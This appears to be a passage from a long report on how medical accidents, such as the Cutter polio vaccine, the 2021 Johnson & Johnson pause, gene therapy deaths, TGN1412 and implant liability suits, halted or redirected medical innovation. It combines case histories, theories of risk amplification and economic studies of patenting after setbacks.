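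Vaccination recovered well. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. Case numbers varied considerably from year to year, but a fall this large is hard to explain unless millions of parents accepted the vaccine. They had strong reasons to accept it, because they had seen what polio did and the government could point to a single faulty manufacturer. The government also tightened the safety tests before vaccination resumed on a large scale.

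### The Johnson & Johnson pause, 2021

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that the United States pause Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48, less than one case per million doses, had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. This combination was so unusual that investigators could suspect the vaccine after only a few cases, and European doctors had recently described a similar reaction to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses related technology.

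The agencies also needed the pause to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. They looked for more cases, found nine, and lifted the pause on 23 April with a warning for women under 50, whose risk was about seven cases per million doses.

Surveys consistently found that confidence in this particular vaccine fell. The polling company YouGov found that the share of Americans who considered it safe dropped from 52 to 37 percent within days. In late April, KFF, a health policy research group, found that 46 percent of adults were confident in its safety, compared with 69 percent for each of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

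The evidence on vaccination in general is less consistent. About a fifth of the unvaccinated adults in KFF's survey said the news had changed their minds in some way, though for some this meant only preferring another brand. The same survey found that the share of adults who had received a dose, or wanted one as soon as possible, had risen from 61 percent in March to 64 percent. Both results can be true, because people may overstate how much a frightening story affected them, and a small number of new refusals could be hidden in a total that was rising for other reasons.

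Daily vaccinations peaked at about 3.4 million in mid-April and then fell. Some commentators blamed the pause, but the timing alone cannot establish how much it contributed, because Johnson & Johnson had supplied less than 5 percent of the doses given by then and many of the people most eager to be vaccinated already had been. A Danish study (Sønderskov, Dinesen and Østergaard, 2021) found that willingness to be vaccinated held up after Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine that March. That result may not apply to the United States, because Danes trust their health authorities more than Americans do.

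The Johnson & Johnson vaccine never recovered from the pause. Americans received only about 19 million doses of it, out of hundreds of millions of COVID-19 vaccinations. In December 2021 CDC advised people to choose other vaccines, and in May 2022 FDA restricted its use after confirming 60 cases of the clotting disorder, nine of them fatal. The vaccine also had other problems. Weeks before the pause, a contractor's factory had spoiled up to 15 million doses, and the rival vaccines had shown higher efficacy in their trials.

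Americans had a good substitute in 2021, so a regulator could restrict one vaccine with little effect on most of them. In 1955 the other companies' vaccines used the same method as Cutter's, and parents who accepted them had to believe that Cutter, not the shared method, was at fault. Both times, demand for protection was strong enough to continue after the loss of one product.

### A moratorium without an accident

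Early patients did badly after xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. In 1984 an infant known as Baby Fae lived for 20 days with a baboon's heart before rejection destroyed it. The *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper* states that scrutiny of a 1964 chimpanzee heart transplant kept surgeons from trying another animal heart for a decade. The table in *How should cardiac xenotransplantation be initiated in Japan?* lists three animal heart transplants in 1968 and 1969, so any pause was much shorter.

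The main call for a moratorium on human xenotransplantation was a response to a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. Pigs carry retroviruses in their own DNA, and laboratory work published in 1997 showed that some of these viruses could infect human cells. An infected patient might pass a new disease to other people. In October 1997, FDA put trials of pig tissue on hold until researchers had tests for the viruses. *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (Bach, Fishman and colleagues, 1998) called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplantation. Its argument centered on the conflict between individual benefit and collective risk. A dying patient can accept a risk to himself, but cannot consent on behalf of his family or the public.

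Several governments acted on similar reasoning. Canada consulted its public and Australia held a national inquiry. Both temporarily stopped clinical xenotransplantation, as did some European countries, and Australia lifted its moratorium in 2009. Governments can therefore halt a whole field before the feared harm happens, as FDA can halt a single trial. The 1970s pause in genetic engineering experiments, Cook-Deegan's standard example of a true moratorium, also came before any injury. Scientists ended it once they had written safety guidelines.

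The moratoria only partly explain why surgeons did not transplant an animal heart into a living patient between 1996 and 2022. A pig heart transplanted in 1996 had lasted seven days. Without genetically altered pigs and better anti-rejection drugs, few surgeons had reason to try again, even where the law allowed it.

In January 2022 surgeons at a university in Baltimore gave a dying man a heart from a pig with ten genetic modifications. The heart infected him with a pig cytomegalovirus that tests before the operation had not detected, and he died two months later. *Xenotransplantation of solid organs* attributes his organ failure and a rejection reaction to the virus. This infection harmed the patient himself, whereas the critics of 1998 had worried most about infections that spread to others. The same university transplanted a second pig heart in September 2023, and that patient died of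 rejection after 40 days.

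## What the cases show about the size and type of harm

Several governments stopped animal-organ transplants before any patient had caught a pig virus, while thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children without stopping the drug industry. The table compares the cases on other points, which may show why. Risks count as hidden if the people responsible kept known dangers or injuries from regulators, volunteers or the public. The last four rows are incidents that halted little or nothing.

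| Case | Exposed | Harmed | Who they were | Risks hidden? | Who halted it | Scope | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitral valve device, 1920s | 7 | 7 died | Gravely ill patients | No | Surgeons and cardiologists | The operation | 19 years |
| Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 | About 120,000 doses with live virus | 169 paralysed, 10 died | Healthy children and their contacts | Officials ignored a warning | Surgeon General | All polio vaccination | About a week for the first batches; Cutter's for good |
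| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | Unknown | More than 10,000 | Unborn children | Disputed | Companies and governments | One drug | Years, then a return under controls |
| Heart transplants, from 1967 | About 100 by the end of 1968 | Nearly all died within a few years | Dying patients | No | Hospitals and surgeons | Most of the field | About 10 years |
| Jarvik-7 as a permanent heart, from 1982 | 5 | 5 died | Dying patients | No | Surgeons, later FDA | One device | For good in this use |
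| Pig tissue, 1997 | Few | None known | Patients, and possibly the public | No | FDA and some governments | Pig tissue; the whole field in some countries | Until tests existed; until 2009 in Australia |
| OTC gene therapy, 1999 | 18 | 1 died | Man with mild disease | Yes | The institute, then FDA | The trial, then one institution | The trial for good; the others more than a year |
| SCID-X1 gene therapy, 2002–03 | 20 | 5 had leukaemia, 1 died | Gravely ill children | No | FDA | One type of vector in blood stem cells | About 3 months before easing |
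| TGN1412, 2006 | 6 | 6 | Healthy men | No | MHRA | One trial, with extra checks on similar drugs | The trial for good; the drug about 7 years |
| BIA 10-2474, Rennes, 2016 | About 90 | 6, of whom 1 died | Healthy volunteers | Disputed | FDA and several companies | All FAAH inhibitors | About a year; some trials for good |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | Millions | 15 had clots, 3 died | Mostly healthy women | No | FDA and CDC | One vaccine | 10 days |
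| Sarepta, 2025 | Hundreds | 3 died | Patients who could not walk | The public learned late of one death | Sarepta and FDA | One company's products | A week for some patients, longer for others |
| CAP-002, 2025 | 1 | 1 died | Gravely ill child | No | Capsida | Two products | For good |
| Gene therapy trials, 1990s | Thousands | 691 died or fell ill | Many had cancer | Mostly unreported | Nobody | None across the field | None |
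| Fialuridine, 1993 | 15 | 7 had liver failure, 5 died | Patients with hepatitis B | Disputed | The researchers | One drug | For good |
| Shanghai gene editing, 2025 | 1 | 1 died | Child with a rare disorder | Yes | Nobody for over a year | Then the researchers only | Five-year bans |
| Zolgensma, 2026 | Thousands | 9 tumours, cause unknown | Children with muscle wasting | Unknown | Nobody by early November | None | None |

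The experimental antiviral drug fialuridine killed five people. *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster* (Attarwala, 2010) discusses those deaths alongside the London trial of TGN1412, which killed nobody but is far better known.

### Numbers, rates and what chance would explain

The number of victims explains very little about how strongly authorities responded. One death led to a hold on eight applications in 2000, and six cases of clotting led to a pause in the use of a vaccine that millions had taken. Thalidomide's toll helped change national laws, but its size did not determine how strict they were. The United States passed the toughest law despite having few victims, while West Germany, with about 5,000, did not require proof of effectiveness until a 1976 law.

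The rate of harm explains the halts somewhat better. All six men who received TGN1412 fell ill, and *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases* reports that five of the 20 children treated for SCID-X1 developed leukaemia within two to six years. But regulators immediately paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine even though it caused clots in only about two people per million doses, and surgeons continued heart transplants for more than a year even though nearly every early patient died.

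A better measure compares the injuries with the number that would have happened anyway:

E = n × b

The expected number of cases, E, is n × b, where n is the number of people treated and b is each person's chance of suffering the same injury over the same period without the treatment. Leukaemia affects roughly one child in 20,000 each year, so among 20 children followed for six years, E is about 0.006, but there were five cases.

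If each of 18 patients in an advanced cancer trial had a 50 percent chance of dying during the study without the treatment, E would be nine. Even if the treatment were harmless, ten or more patients would die in about 41 percent of such trials, so a tenth death would be almost no evidence that the treatment was harmful.

This comparison explains why two cases of leukaemia stopped trials across the United States, while hundreds of deaths and illnesses in the 1990s went almost unnoticed. It also explains why the response to the vaccine's unusual clots was quick, and why the nine reports of tumours after Zolgensma are so hard to interpret.

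Regulators who fear a severe or irreversible harm may act on suspicion, without waiting for such a comparison. FDA had no such figure when it imposed the second hold on RGX-121 (Alvarado, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*, 2026), and the pig virus holds came before any injury.

### Healthy victims and hidden risks

In many of the best-known cases, including the Pennsylvania death, the London and Rennes trials and the two vaccine pauses, the people harmed were healthy or mildly ill. When someone in good health is injured, the cause is clearer and there is less benefit to weigh against the harm. The same reaction can therefore be acceptable in one group but not in another. TGN1412 caused a cytokine storm in healthy men, and its trial ended. CAR-T therapy, in which doctors engineer a patient's T cells to attack other cells, often causes a similar reaction,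 but doctors have used it against blood cancers since 2017 because it can save patients who have no other options.

Companies are now testing CAR-T in autoimmune diseases, for which many patients have other treatments. Wu (2026), in *Novartis, Bristol Myers pause autoimmune CAR-T trials due to safety concerns*, reported that Novartis had stopped developing one CAR-T therapy for several diseases and that Bristol Myers Squibb had paused another, both because of side effects in the trials.

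Harm to patients who were already sick can also halt a technology. The SCID children and the girl who received CAP-002 were gravely ill, and most heart surgeons stopped operating even though their patients were about to die. In all these cases, doctors could still tell that the treatment was causing the damage.

Jesse Gelsinger's death was enough to end the trial he was in, and the violations widened the halt. The institute stopped the trial as soon as he died, before inspectors had examined its records. FDA stopped the institute's other trials four months later, after inspectors had examined them. This order of events supports a narrower claim than the popular explanation, which attributes what happened after 1999 to concealment. Gelsinger's father put that explanation most directly. "All research subjects really want is to be able to trust the system," he wrote in 2001, in a passage that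 Yarborough quotes.

Concealment can also prevent a halt, as it did in Shanghai for more than a year. An ignored warning does not always cause lasting damage. Americans returned to polio vaccination within months of the Cutter injuries, though parents may not have known that officials had been warned.

### Shared mechanisms, benefits, alternatives and novelty

The clearest explanation for a broad halt is that several products might share the cause of the harm. After the leukaemias, the CAP-002 death and the Rennes death, officials or companies stopped treatments that had harmed nobody but shared a type of vector, a capsid or a target with the treatment that had. The suspicion about FAAH, the Rennes drug's target, was mistaken according to both *Beyond Body Weight* and the regulators, but it still determined how far that halt reached.

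The shared cause can be manufacturing or supervision as well as biology. In 1955 the Surgeon General suspended every company's polio vaccine because other factories might have made Cutter's mistake, and the Pennsylvania trials halted in 2000 had the same supervisors. TGN1412 is a partial exception because many trials were testing antibodies, but the MHRA added checks only for drugs that acted on the immune system in a new way.

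Lack of proven benefit could explain the halts that followed the Pennsylvania trial, which could not have helped its volunteers, and the first heart transplants. It doesn't explain the SCID-X1 case, because that treatment had worked best of the gene therapies in the table and FDA's hold on it was the broadest. The treatment's benefit probably shortened the hold. According to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, FDA's advisers met at the end of February 2003 to find safeguards that would let trials for life-threatening diseases continue.

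Treatments are also easier to withdraw when patients have alternatives. Americans could give up the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because they had two others. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug that sometimes destroyed the liver, stayed on the American market until 2000, by which time doctors could prescribe two newer drugs of the same type. But patients' need cannot keep a treatment going if nobody knows how to make it safe. Capsida closed its CAP-002 programme for good even though, as Huxiu notes, no approved treatment addresses the cause of the disease it was meant to treat.

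Of the eight explanations, novelty explains formal halts least well. Heart transplants were new in 1968, and surgeons ignored the cardiologists who asked for a pause. FAAH inhibitors were not especially new in 2016, since companies had already tested several in people, but trials of these drugs stopped together. Novelty may matter more to investors and volunteers. In 1999 gene therapy had no approved product, so nobody could point to patients it was routinely helping. Fialuridine killed five patients, but it belonged to a family of antiviral drugs that doctors were already using against HIV, and in 1998 the FDA approved a related drug for hepatitis B.

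### Three theories of how people react to accidents

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people treat an accident as a signal about future danger, and he and his colleagues called what it signals the accident's "signal value". A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because the public thinks it understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause far more, because it suggests that experts do not understand the technology or cannot control it.

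Slovic's theory explains why one death in an unfamiliar field can matter more than many in a familiar one, and why a company might close a trial in which nobody had been treated. It explains thalidomide less well. The disaster revealed a danger that might have applied to many drugs, since few companies had tested whether their products harmed embryos. By Slovic's reasoning, the public should have become wary of new medicines generally. Peltzman's critics looked for such an effect in Britain and found no clear break in drug innovation when the news came out, although their data were limited.

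Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) made signal value part of a broader account in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on information about a hazard, and each may strengthen or weaken the message. Heavy coverage, open disputes between experts, dramatic presentation and symbolic images tend to increase alarm. People then change their behaviour, which causes effects such as lost sales, new rules and damage to other technologies. People are especially alarmed to discover that managers have hidden a risk, because the discovery undermines every later reassurance.

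Two incidents outside medicine resemble several of the medical cases. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant probably killed nobody through radiation, but it led to stricter rules across the industry and public opposition to nuclear power. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25 percent. The drop also affected French producers, who had at first welcomed their Swiss rivals' trouble. Consumers avoided safe cheese along with the contaminated cheese, much as some volunteers may have avoided gene therapy in 2000.

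Heart transplantation is a poor example of a technology halted by a single incident. In 1968 it drew huge press coverage and a public quarrel among eminent doctors, but surgeons still performed about 100 transplants that year and stopped mainly because their patients died. Cutter's vaccine also had all the conditions for lasting alarm, but vaccination recovered.

Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, acknowledge critics' more basic complaint that the framework cannot be tested because it explains reactions only after they have happened. A study they summarise applied it to America's opioid crisis, in which the response stayed muted before 2011 while the harm grew. The framework helped the researchers organise the history but not judge whether the response was appropriate, and it gave too little weight to economic incentives. Defenders reply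 that a framework can be useful without making predictions. That is reasonable for a historian, but it does little to help someone forecast how people will react to one injury.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, causes harm or shows that harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most such events change which issues dominate debate in a policy area, and that interest groups often try to widen or contain the debate afterwards.

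This theory concerns rules rather than halts. The London and Rennes trials support it well, since each prompted new European guidance (*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*). The guidance revised after Rennes took effect in February 2018 (*The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*).

Thalidomide's injuries accumulated over years, but Americans learned of them suddenly, when Senator Kefauver's bill was already before Congress. John Kingdon, who introduced the idea of a focusing event, argued that such events let people attach solutions they already favour to a new problem. This explains how a safety disaster produced a rule about effectiveness.

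The theory does not forecast well. DeLeo and colleagues stress that nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will attract, and that many disasters change nothing. Research they cite also suggests that openings for new policy seldom come from isolated events and more often come after experience accumulates. The theory also explains little about the surgeons who stopped transplanting hearts in 1970 without waiting for a legislature.

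### Selection, bundled causes and hindsight

Historians remember Gelsinger because so much followed his death. A list of famous cases will therefore overstate how often one injury stops a technology. Federal agencies found roughly 700 deaths and illnesses in the decade's gene therapy trials. If only his death disrupted the field, the proportion was about 0.14 percent. That figure is crude, because the treatments did not cause all of those illnesses, but it suggests that one death does not usually halt a field.

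Incidents that did not lead to a broad halt also weaken the usual explanations. The fialuridine trial resembled the Pennsylvania trial in many ways. The treatment was experimental, its benefit was unproven, the injuries surprised the researchers, and most of the patients were not close to death. FDA and outside panels disagreed about whether the investigators had behaved properly. Nearly half of the patients had liver failure, yet the halt was limited to one drug. Someone who studied only the Pennsylvania trial could easily conclude that these features explained gene therapy's troubles.

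The causes also occur together. Gelsinger was mildly ill, his trial offered no benefit, the researchers had reported badly, and his field was new. Eight yes-or-no explanations can combine in 256 ways, but the table has only 17 cases. No statistical method could reliably separate the explanations with so few cases, especially since people can disagree about how to fill in the table.

Some later accounts contain errors that make the danger look more obvious than it was. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies* says the six London men received TGN1412 simultaneously, at the highest dose that had caused no harm in animals. In fact, staff treated them over the course of an hour, at a dose that Attarwala correctly gives as one five-hundredth of the amount found safe in animals. *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing* faults the Pennsylvania researchers for not telling Gelsinger about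 three monkey deaths. If this refers to the October 1998 experiment, two monkeys died, and neither had received the type of vector used in his trial.

### What decides a halt, its scope and its length

The order of events within a case is better evidence than comparisons between very different technologies, because the patients, the regulator and the public mood stay roughly the same there. This evidence supports three conclusions, some more strongly than others.

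The firmest finding is that a halt usually begins when someone with the power to stop a technology sees an injury that illness or chance cannot easily explain. One such injury can be enough. The victim's good health matters partly because it rules out other explanations. Fear of a grave future harm can also be enough, as with pig viruses, but fewer of the cases fit this pattern.

The scope of a formal halt depends on how far officials or companies think the cause extends, and it often grows as they learn more. FDA imposed its 2003 holds after learning of a second child with a leukaemia-like illness in France, and it asked Sarepta for a wider pause after a death in a trial of another product with the same vector. Concealing risks can also widen a halt, because it gives officials reason to doubt everything the same people supervise.

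The length of a halt is harder to explain. Halts end quickly when investigators can identify the people at risk or the faulty batch, and when patients badly need the treatment. They last longer when nobody can remove the danger, as with heart transplants before cyclosporine. Money also matters, since TeGenero went bankrupt before anyone could try a lower dose. The attitude of individual officials may matter too. BioPharma Dive's news collection *Gene Therapy* reports that gene therapy companies rallied on news that Vinay Prasad, the FDA official who oversaw such treatments during the Sarepta dispute, was leaving.

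These conclusions apply to formal halts and to decisions by surgeons and companies. Novelty, distrust and the lack of any successful product may better explain why investors and volunteers stay away, but the case histories provide much weaker evidence for that. FDA records the dates of its holds and the reasons for them, whereas investors who decide against a company seldom record why.

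## Statistical studies of innovation after accidents and lawsuits

Economists study how companies and investors react to accidents by counting patents, new products and applications to regulators. They then have to estimate what the counts would have been without the accident, as Peltzman tried to do for the 1962 drug law.

### Two ways to estimate a chilling effect

In the simpler design, researchers count each company's or university's patents before and after the accident and estimate the average change. Because this compares each organisation with itself, permanent differences between organisations, such as Pfizer's size compared with a start-up's, cannot distort the result, but anything else that changed in the same years still can. If the stock market crashed a few months after the accident, researchers using this design would attribute the effects of both to the accident.

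The second design, difference-in-differences, adds a group that the accident did not affect:

effect = (A_after − A_before) − (U_after − U_before)

Here A is the average count in the affected group and U the average in the unaffected group. A crash that hits both groups equally cancels out. The method assumes that the two averages would have moved in parallel without the accident, and researchers check whether they did so in earlier years. It also assumes that the accident did not change U. If companies moved engineers from the affected products to the others, U would rise and the method would exaggerate the damage.

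### Patents after the gene therapy and antibody setbacks

Kapoor and Klueter (2020), in *Progress and setbacks*, applied the first design to gene therapy and to monoclonal antibodies, the class of drugs that includes TGN1412. They used patents filed worldwide between 1982 and 2015, about 19,000 for gene therapy and 21,000 for antibodies. To check when each field had its bad years, they used software to count the negative and positive words in more than 7,000 articles from newspapers, magazines and scientific journals. Coverage of antibodies was unusually negative from 1989 to 1992, and coverage of gene therapy from 1999 to 2002.

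Most of the antibody setbacks happened because the drugs did too little for patients. By the start of the 1990s, 15 of 16 leading antibodies had failed in clinical development for this reason. Centoxin, a sepsis treatment, went on sale in Europe in 1991 but left the market at the end of 1992, after data showed unexpectedly high death rates in some patients.

Kapoor and Klueter then modelled each organisation's yearly patents:

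log(expected patents) = organisation's own baseline + b × after + controls

The term "after" is 1 in the three years following the setbacks and 0 in the five years before that. The controls include the organisation's recent patents and its country's income. For antibodies b was −0.28, so organisations applied for 24 percent fewer patents a year in 1993–1995 than in 1988–1992 (e^−0.28 = 0.76). For gene therapy they applied for 11 percent fewer a year in 2003–2005 than in 1998–2002. The gene therapy estimate only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percent.

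The 11 percent fall in gene therapy was much milder than popular accounts of a decade-long stall suggest. Antibody patents fell further, yet antibodies recovered sooner, so the size of the initial fall was a poor guide to the length of the slump. ReoPro, a successful antibody drug for the heart, was approved in 1994, within two years of the field's worst news, and within two decades antibodies made up five of the world's ten best-selling drugs. Gene therapy did not receive its first European approval until 2012.

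The averages also hide opposite reactions. The model's coefficients imply these changes in patenting:

| | Antibodies, 1993–1995 | Gene therapy, 2003–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Public research organisations | No clear change | Up about 15 percent |
| Pharmaceutical companies founded before 1976 | Down about 33 percent | Down about 23 percent |
| Biotechnology companies founded since | No clear change | Down about 29 percent |

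Universities and public institutes kept gene therapy research going while companies cut back. Merck and Pfizer shrank or sold their gene therapy units. Publicly traded companies accounted for most of the corporate decline, and the fall among privately financed companies was too small to distinguish from no change. In countries where investors can easily move their money, such as the United States, Britain and Switzerland, funding had entered gene therapy quickly and also left quickly, and gene therapy patenting fell to about three-quarters of its earlier rate. Patenting rose slightly where capital moves less freely.

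### Why the gene therapy result cannot isolate one death

Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999 and the leukaemias reported in 2002 are both in the model's "before" period. If his death led companies to cut research in 2000 and 2001, those low years would be part of the baseline, and the model would underestimate the damage. Any decline after 2002 could equally be a response to the leukaemias, to the FDA's holds of January 2003 or to the weakness of the vectors. Comparing patents on adenoviral vectors, the type Gelsinger received, with patents on retroviral ones in 2000 and 2001 would be a better test of his death's effect.

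Internet company shares also collapsed in this period, which made money scarce for young technology firms. Kapoor and Klueter respond that antibody patenting did not fall at the same time. They estimate that it rose by about 12 percent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. This check is reasonable but incomplete, because antibodies had products on sale by 2002, and nervous investors may have kept their money in antibodies while withdrawing it from a field that had none. Listed companies in open capital markets cut back most, which fits a market crash about as well as it fits a reaction to patients' injuries.

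Gene patents were a separate problem because many from the period of the Human Genome Project, an international effort to map all human genes that ran until 2003, mentioned gene therapy only in passing. The researchers removed about a third of the patents carrying the gene therapy code, on the advice of a senior gene therapy scientist. They also repeated the analysis without 80 organisations that had taken part in the project and found the same pattern.

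TGN1412 is a cleaner comparison because no other major antibody accident happened at the same time. Press coverage of antibodies turned sharply negative in 2006 and returned to normal the following year. Kapoor and Klueter treated the episode as one company's problem and did not estimate its effect on patents. Word counts from articles show only how the press reacted, but they are consistent with the steady number of British trial applications after 2006.

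### How suppliers can halt a technology

Companies outside the medical industry can also halt medical products. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies one such case. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but later found that they were breaking up inside patients and that the surrounding bone was wasting away. In January 1990, the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against using any more of them, and in June the company filed for bankruptcy.

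Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek its polymer and could still pay. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from this use. It faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Women with silicone breast implants were suing the suppliers of silicone at about the same time.

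DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. These companies had also supplied materials for heart valves, pacemakers and sutures, which were not involved in the injuries. Some implant makers had no other source, and others stockpiled what they could still buy.

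A simple model shows why suppliers left the market when they could have raised their prices. Suppose that at a price p, between 0 and 1, a share 1 − p of implant makers buy the material. Each sale also brings the supplier an expected legal cost, l. Ignoring production costs, the supplier's profit is

(p − l)(1 − p)

The most profitable price is (1 + l)/2, at which a share (1 − l)/2 of implant makers buy. A higher legal cost l therefore raises the price and reduces the number of buyers. Once l reaches 1, no price anyone would pay covers the legal cost, and the supplier does best to stop selling. A large company loses almost nothing by leaving. For polymers, one estimate put the implant market at 0.005 percent of the revenue from other industries.

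Galasso and Luo used difference-in-differences to measure the lawsuits' effect on invention. They sorted about 46,600 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into some 2,700 narrow technical categories and compared implant categories with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants, so the result concerns products that had not caused the lawsuits. Before 1990, the average implant category received 0.52 fewer patents a year than the average non-implant category. From 1990 the non-implant average was 2.06, so without the lawsuits the implant average should have been about 2.06 − 0.52 = 1.54. The actual average was 0.56, or 36 percent, lower.

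The two groups moved in parallel until 1989. A gap opened in 1990 and was four times as wide by 1995, which is consistent with more and more suppliers leaving. Applications to the FDA for the highest-risk implants also fell, by about half in the researchers' preferred estimate.

To test whether the decline came from patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued, the researchers looked at foreign companies, which faced the same patients and courts when they sold in the United States but could buy materials from suppliers elsewhere. Implant patents fell much more among American companies than among foreign ones, and patenting by non-American inventors did not decline significantly in British, French or German records. The shortage of materials is therefore the best explanation for most of the fall, though the drop in the first year, before some of the largest suppliers had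 left, may partly reflect worry about the coming shortage.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects companies that only supply materials from lawsuits over the finished implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the law. Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration and do not try to measure the law's exact effect. If the law did bring the recovery, a legislature can undo a chilling effect, though slowly. The recovery did not overshoot, which suggests that many of the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed.

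The researchers estimate that the lost devices cost Americans at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the injuries those devices might have caused.

### Lawsuits against the makers themselves

Lawsuits against the company that made the product do less widespread damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. They looked at mass litigation, in which a federal court handles many patients' claims together. Sixteen of the companies faced such litigation, with about 215,000 individual cases in total.

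In product categories that at some point attracted lawsuits, a company had a 37 percent chance of applying to the FDA for at least one new product in a year without active litigation. While lawsuits were running, typically for about seven years, that chance fell by about 40 percent. Rival companies selling the same type of device also became less likely to apply, though the drop was about half as large. Applications for other products did not decline, even when the products were closely related. A company sued over one type of hip implant, for example, went on introducing other types.

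Applications recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended, however long the lawsuits had lasted, so the companies seem to have been waiting for the courts. They may have done so partly on legal advice, since a patient's lawyer can present a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective. Liability rules meant to punish unsafe products can therefore delay their replacement.

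Publicity also affected the likelihood of lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many injuries and malfunctions in summaries that it did not publish. Companies submitted 5.8 million such reports. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but that the unpublished reports made no difference. Patients' lawyers search the FDA's public database for possible cases, so harm missing from it seldom reached a court.

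These were among the largest device companies in the world, with many other products to sell. Little can be inferred from the results about a firm as small as TeGenero, which could not have waited out seven years of litigation. The companies may also have differed from their rivals in ways that caused both the lawsuits and the slowdown. The researchers addressed this with two natural experiments, one based on the unpublished reports and the other on a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded the most strictly reviewed devices from many claims. Both gave larger estimates of the decline than the basic comparison.

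### Overdoses that led to safer scanners

In October 2009 FDA announced that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain CT scans. The hospital had changed the scanner's settings a year earlier. The New York Times followed with more than 20 articles on radiation in medicine, and FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. FDA's investigators concluded that the scanners would not have caused overdoses if staff had used them as the makers specified.

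*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares eight categories of radiation safety patents, such as shielding and exposure control, with 132 other patent categories for the same kinds of machine. After 2010, the safety categories received an average of 1.78 more patents a year than expected from the comparison, an increase of about 110 percent. Companies also applied to the FDA to sell about 30 percent more new radiation-based imaging products than expected, although that estimate is less certain.

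There were only eight safety categories, so a few with many patents could account for much of the result. Companies may also have moved engineers from the comparison categories to safety, which would exaggerate the difference. Measured against less closely related devices, the increase was between 56 and 87 percent. It fell to 36 percent when the researchers also excluded every company that patented in both groups. Every comparison showed an increase, but the doubling is probably an upper estimate.

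Some of the new features were simple, such as alerts when a dose looked too high. Others relied on a long-neglected method of building the image that was slower and gave poorer pictures but needed far less radiation. After 2010, doctors became more cautious about using the old machines and ordered fewer high-radiation scans, while hospitals became more willing to pay for safer CT scanners and more likely to replace or upgrade the ones they had.

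*Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports an earlier study by Galasso and Luo, in which device patents fell by 14 percent in states that had limited malpractice claims. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics. This is likely because doctors who worry less about lawsuits are less willing to pay for equipment that prevents injuries. Device makers often argue the opposite, that lawsuits discourage invention and limits on damages would encourage it.

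### Fewer checks on established devices

Regulators often tighten their rules after an accident, and the new rules may slow invention for years after the fear has passed. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happens when the FDA loosens its rules. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, usually need clinical evidence before they can be sold. Class II devices usually need only to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and most Class I devices need no review before sale.

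After FDA moved device types such as soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, patents and applications for new devices more than doubled compared with similar types that were not reclassified. Severe injuries did not rise by a statistically significant amount, but the estimate suggests more hospitalisations, and 12 reclassifications are too few to rule out a real increase.

More surprisingly, after devices moved from Class II to Class I, reports of hospitalisation fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to the comparison devices, and the share of device types with at least one safety-related patent a year roughly doubled. Rogers attributes this largely to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given makers a partial defence in court, which they lost when their devices no longer needed review. Large companies, which have assets for patients to claim, improved safety more than small ones, probably because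 small companies can escape large claims through bankruptcy.

Safety tended to improve after reclassification only for device types that had existed for about 30 years (for moves out of Class III) or 63 years (for moves out of Class II). For younger types, the share of serious injuries among all reported problems was more likely to rise, because doctors and manufacturers were still discovering how the devices could fail. FDA also chose types that it already considered relatively safe, and none was a radically new technology. The results are therefore good evidence against keeping strict review forever, but they give little support for relaxing it on new technologies.

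### When harm chills a field, and when it redirects it

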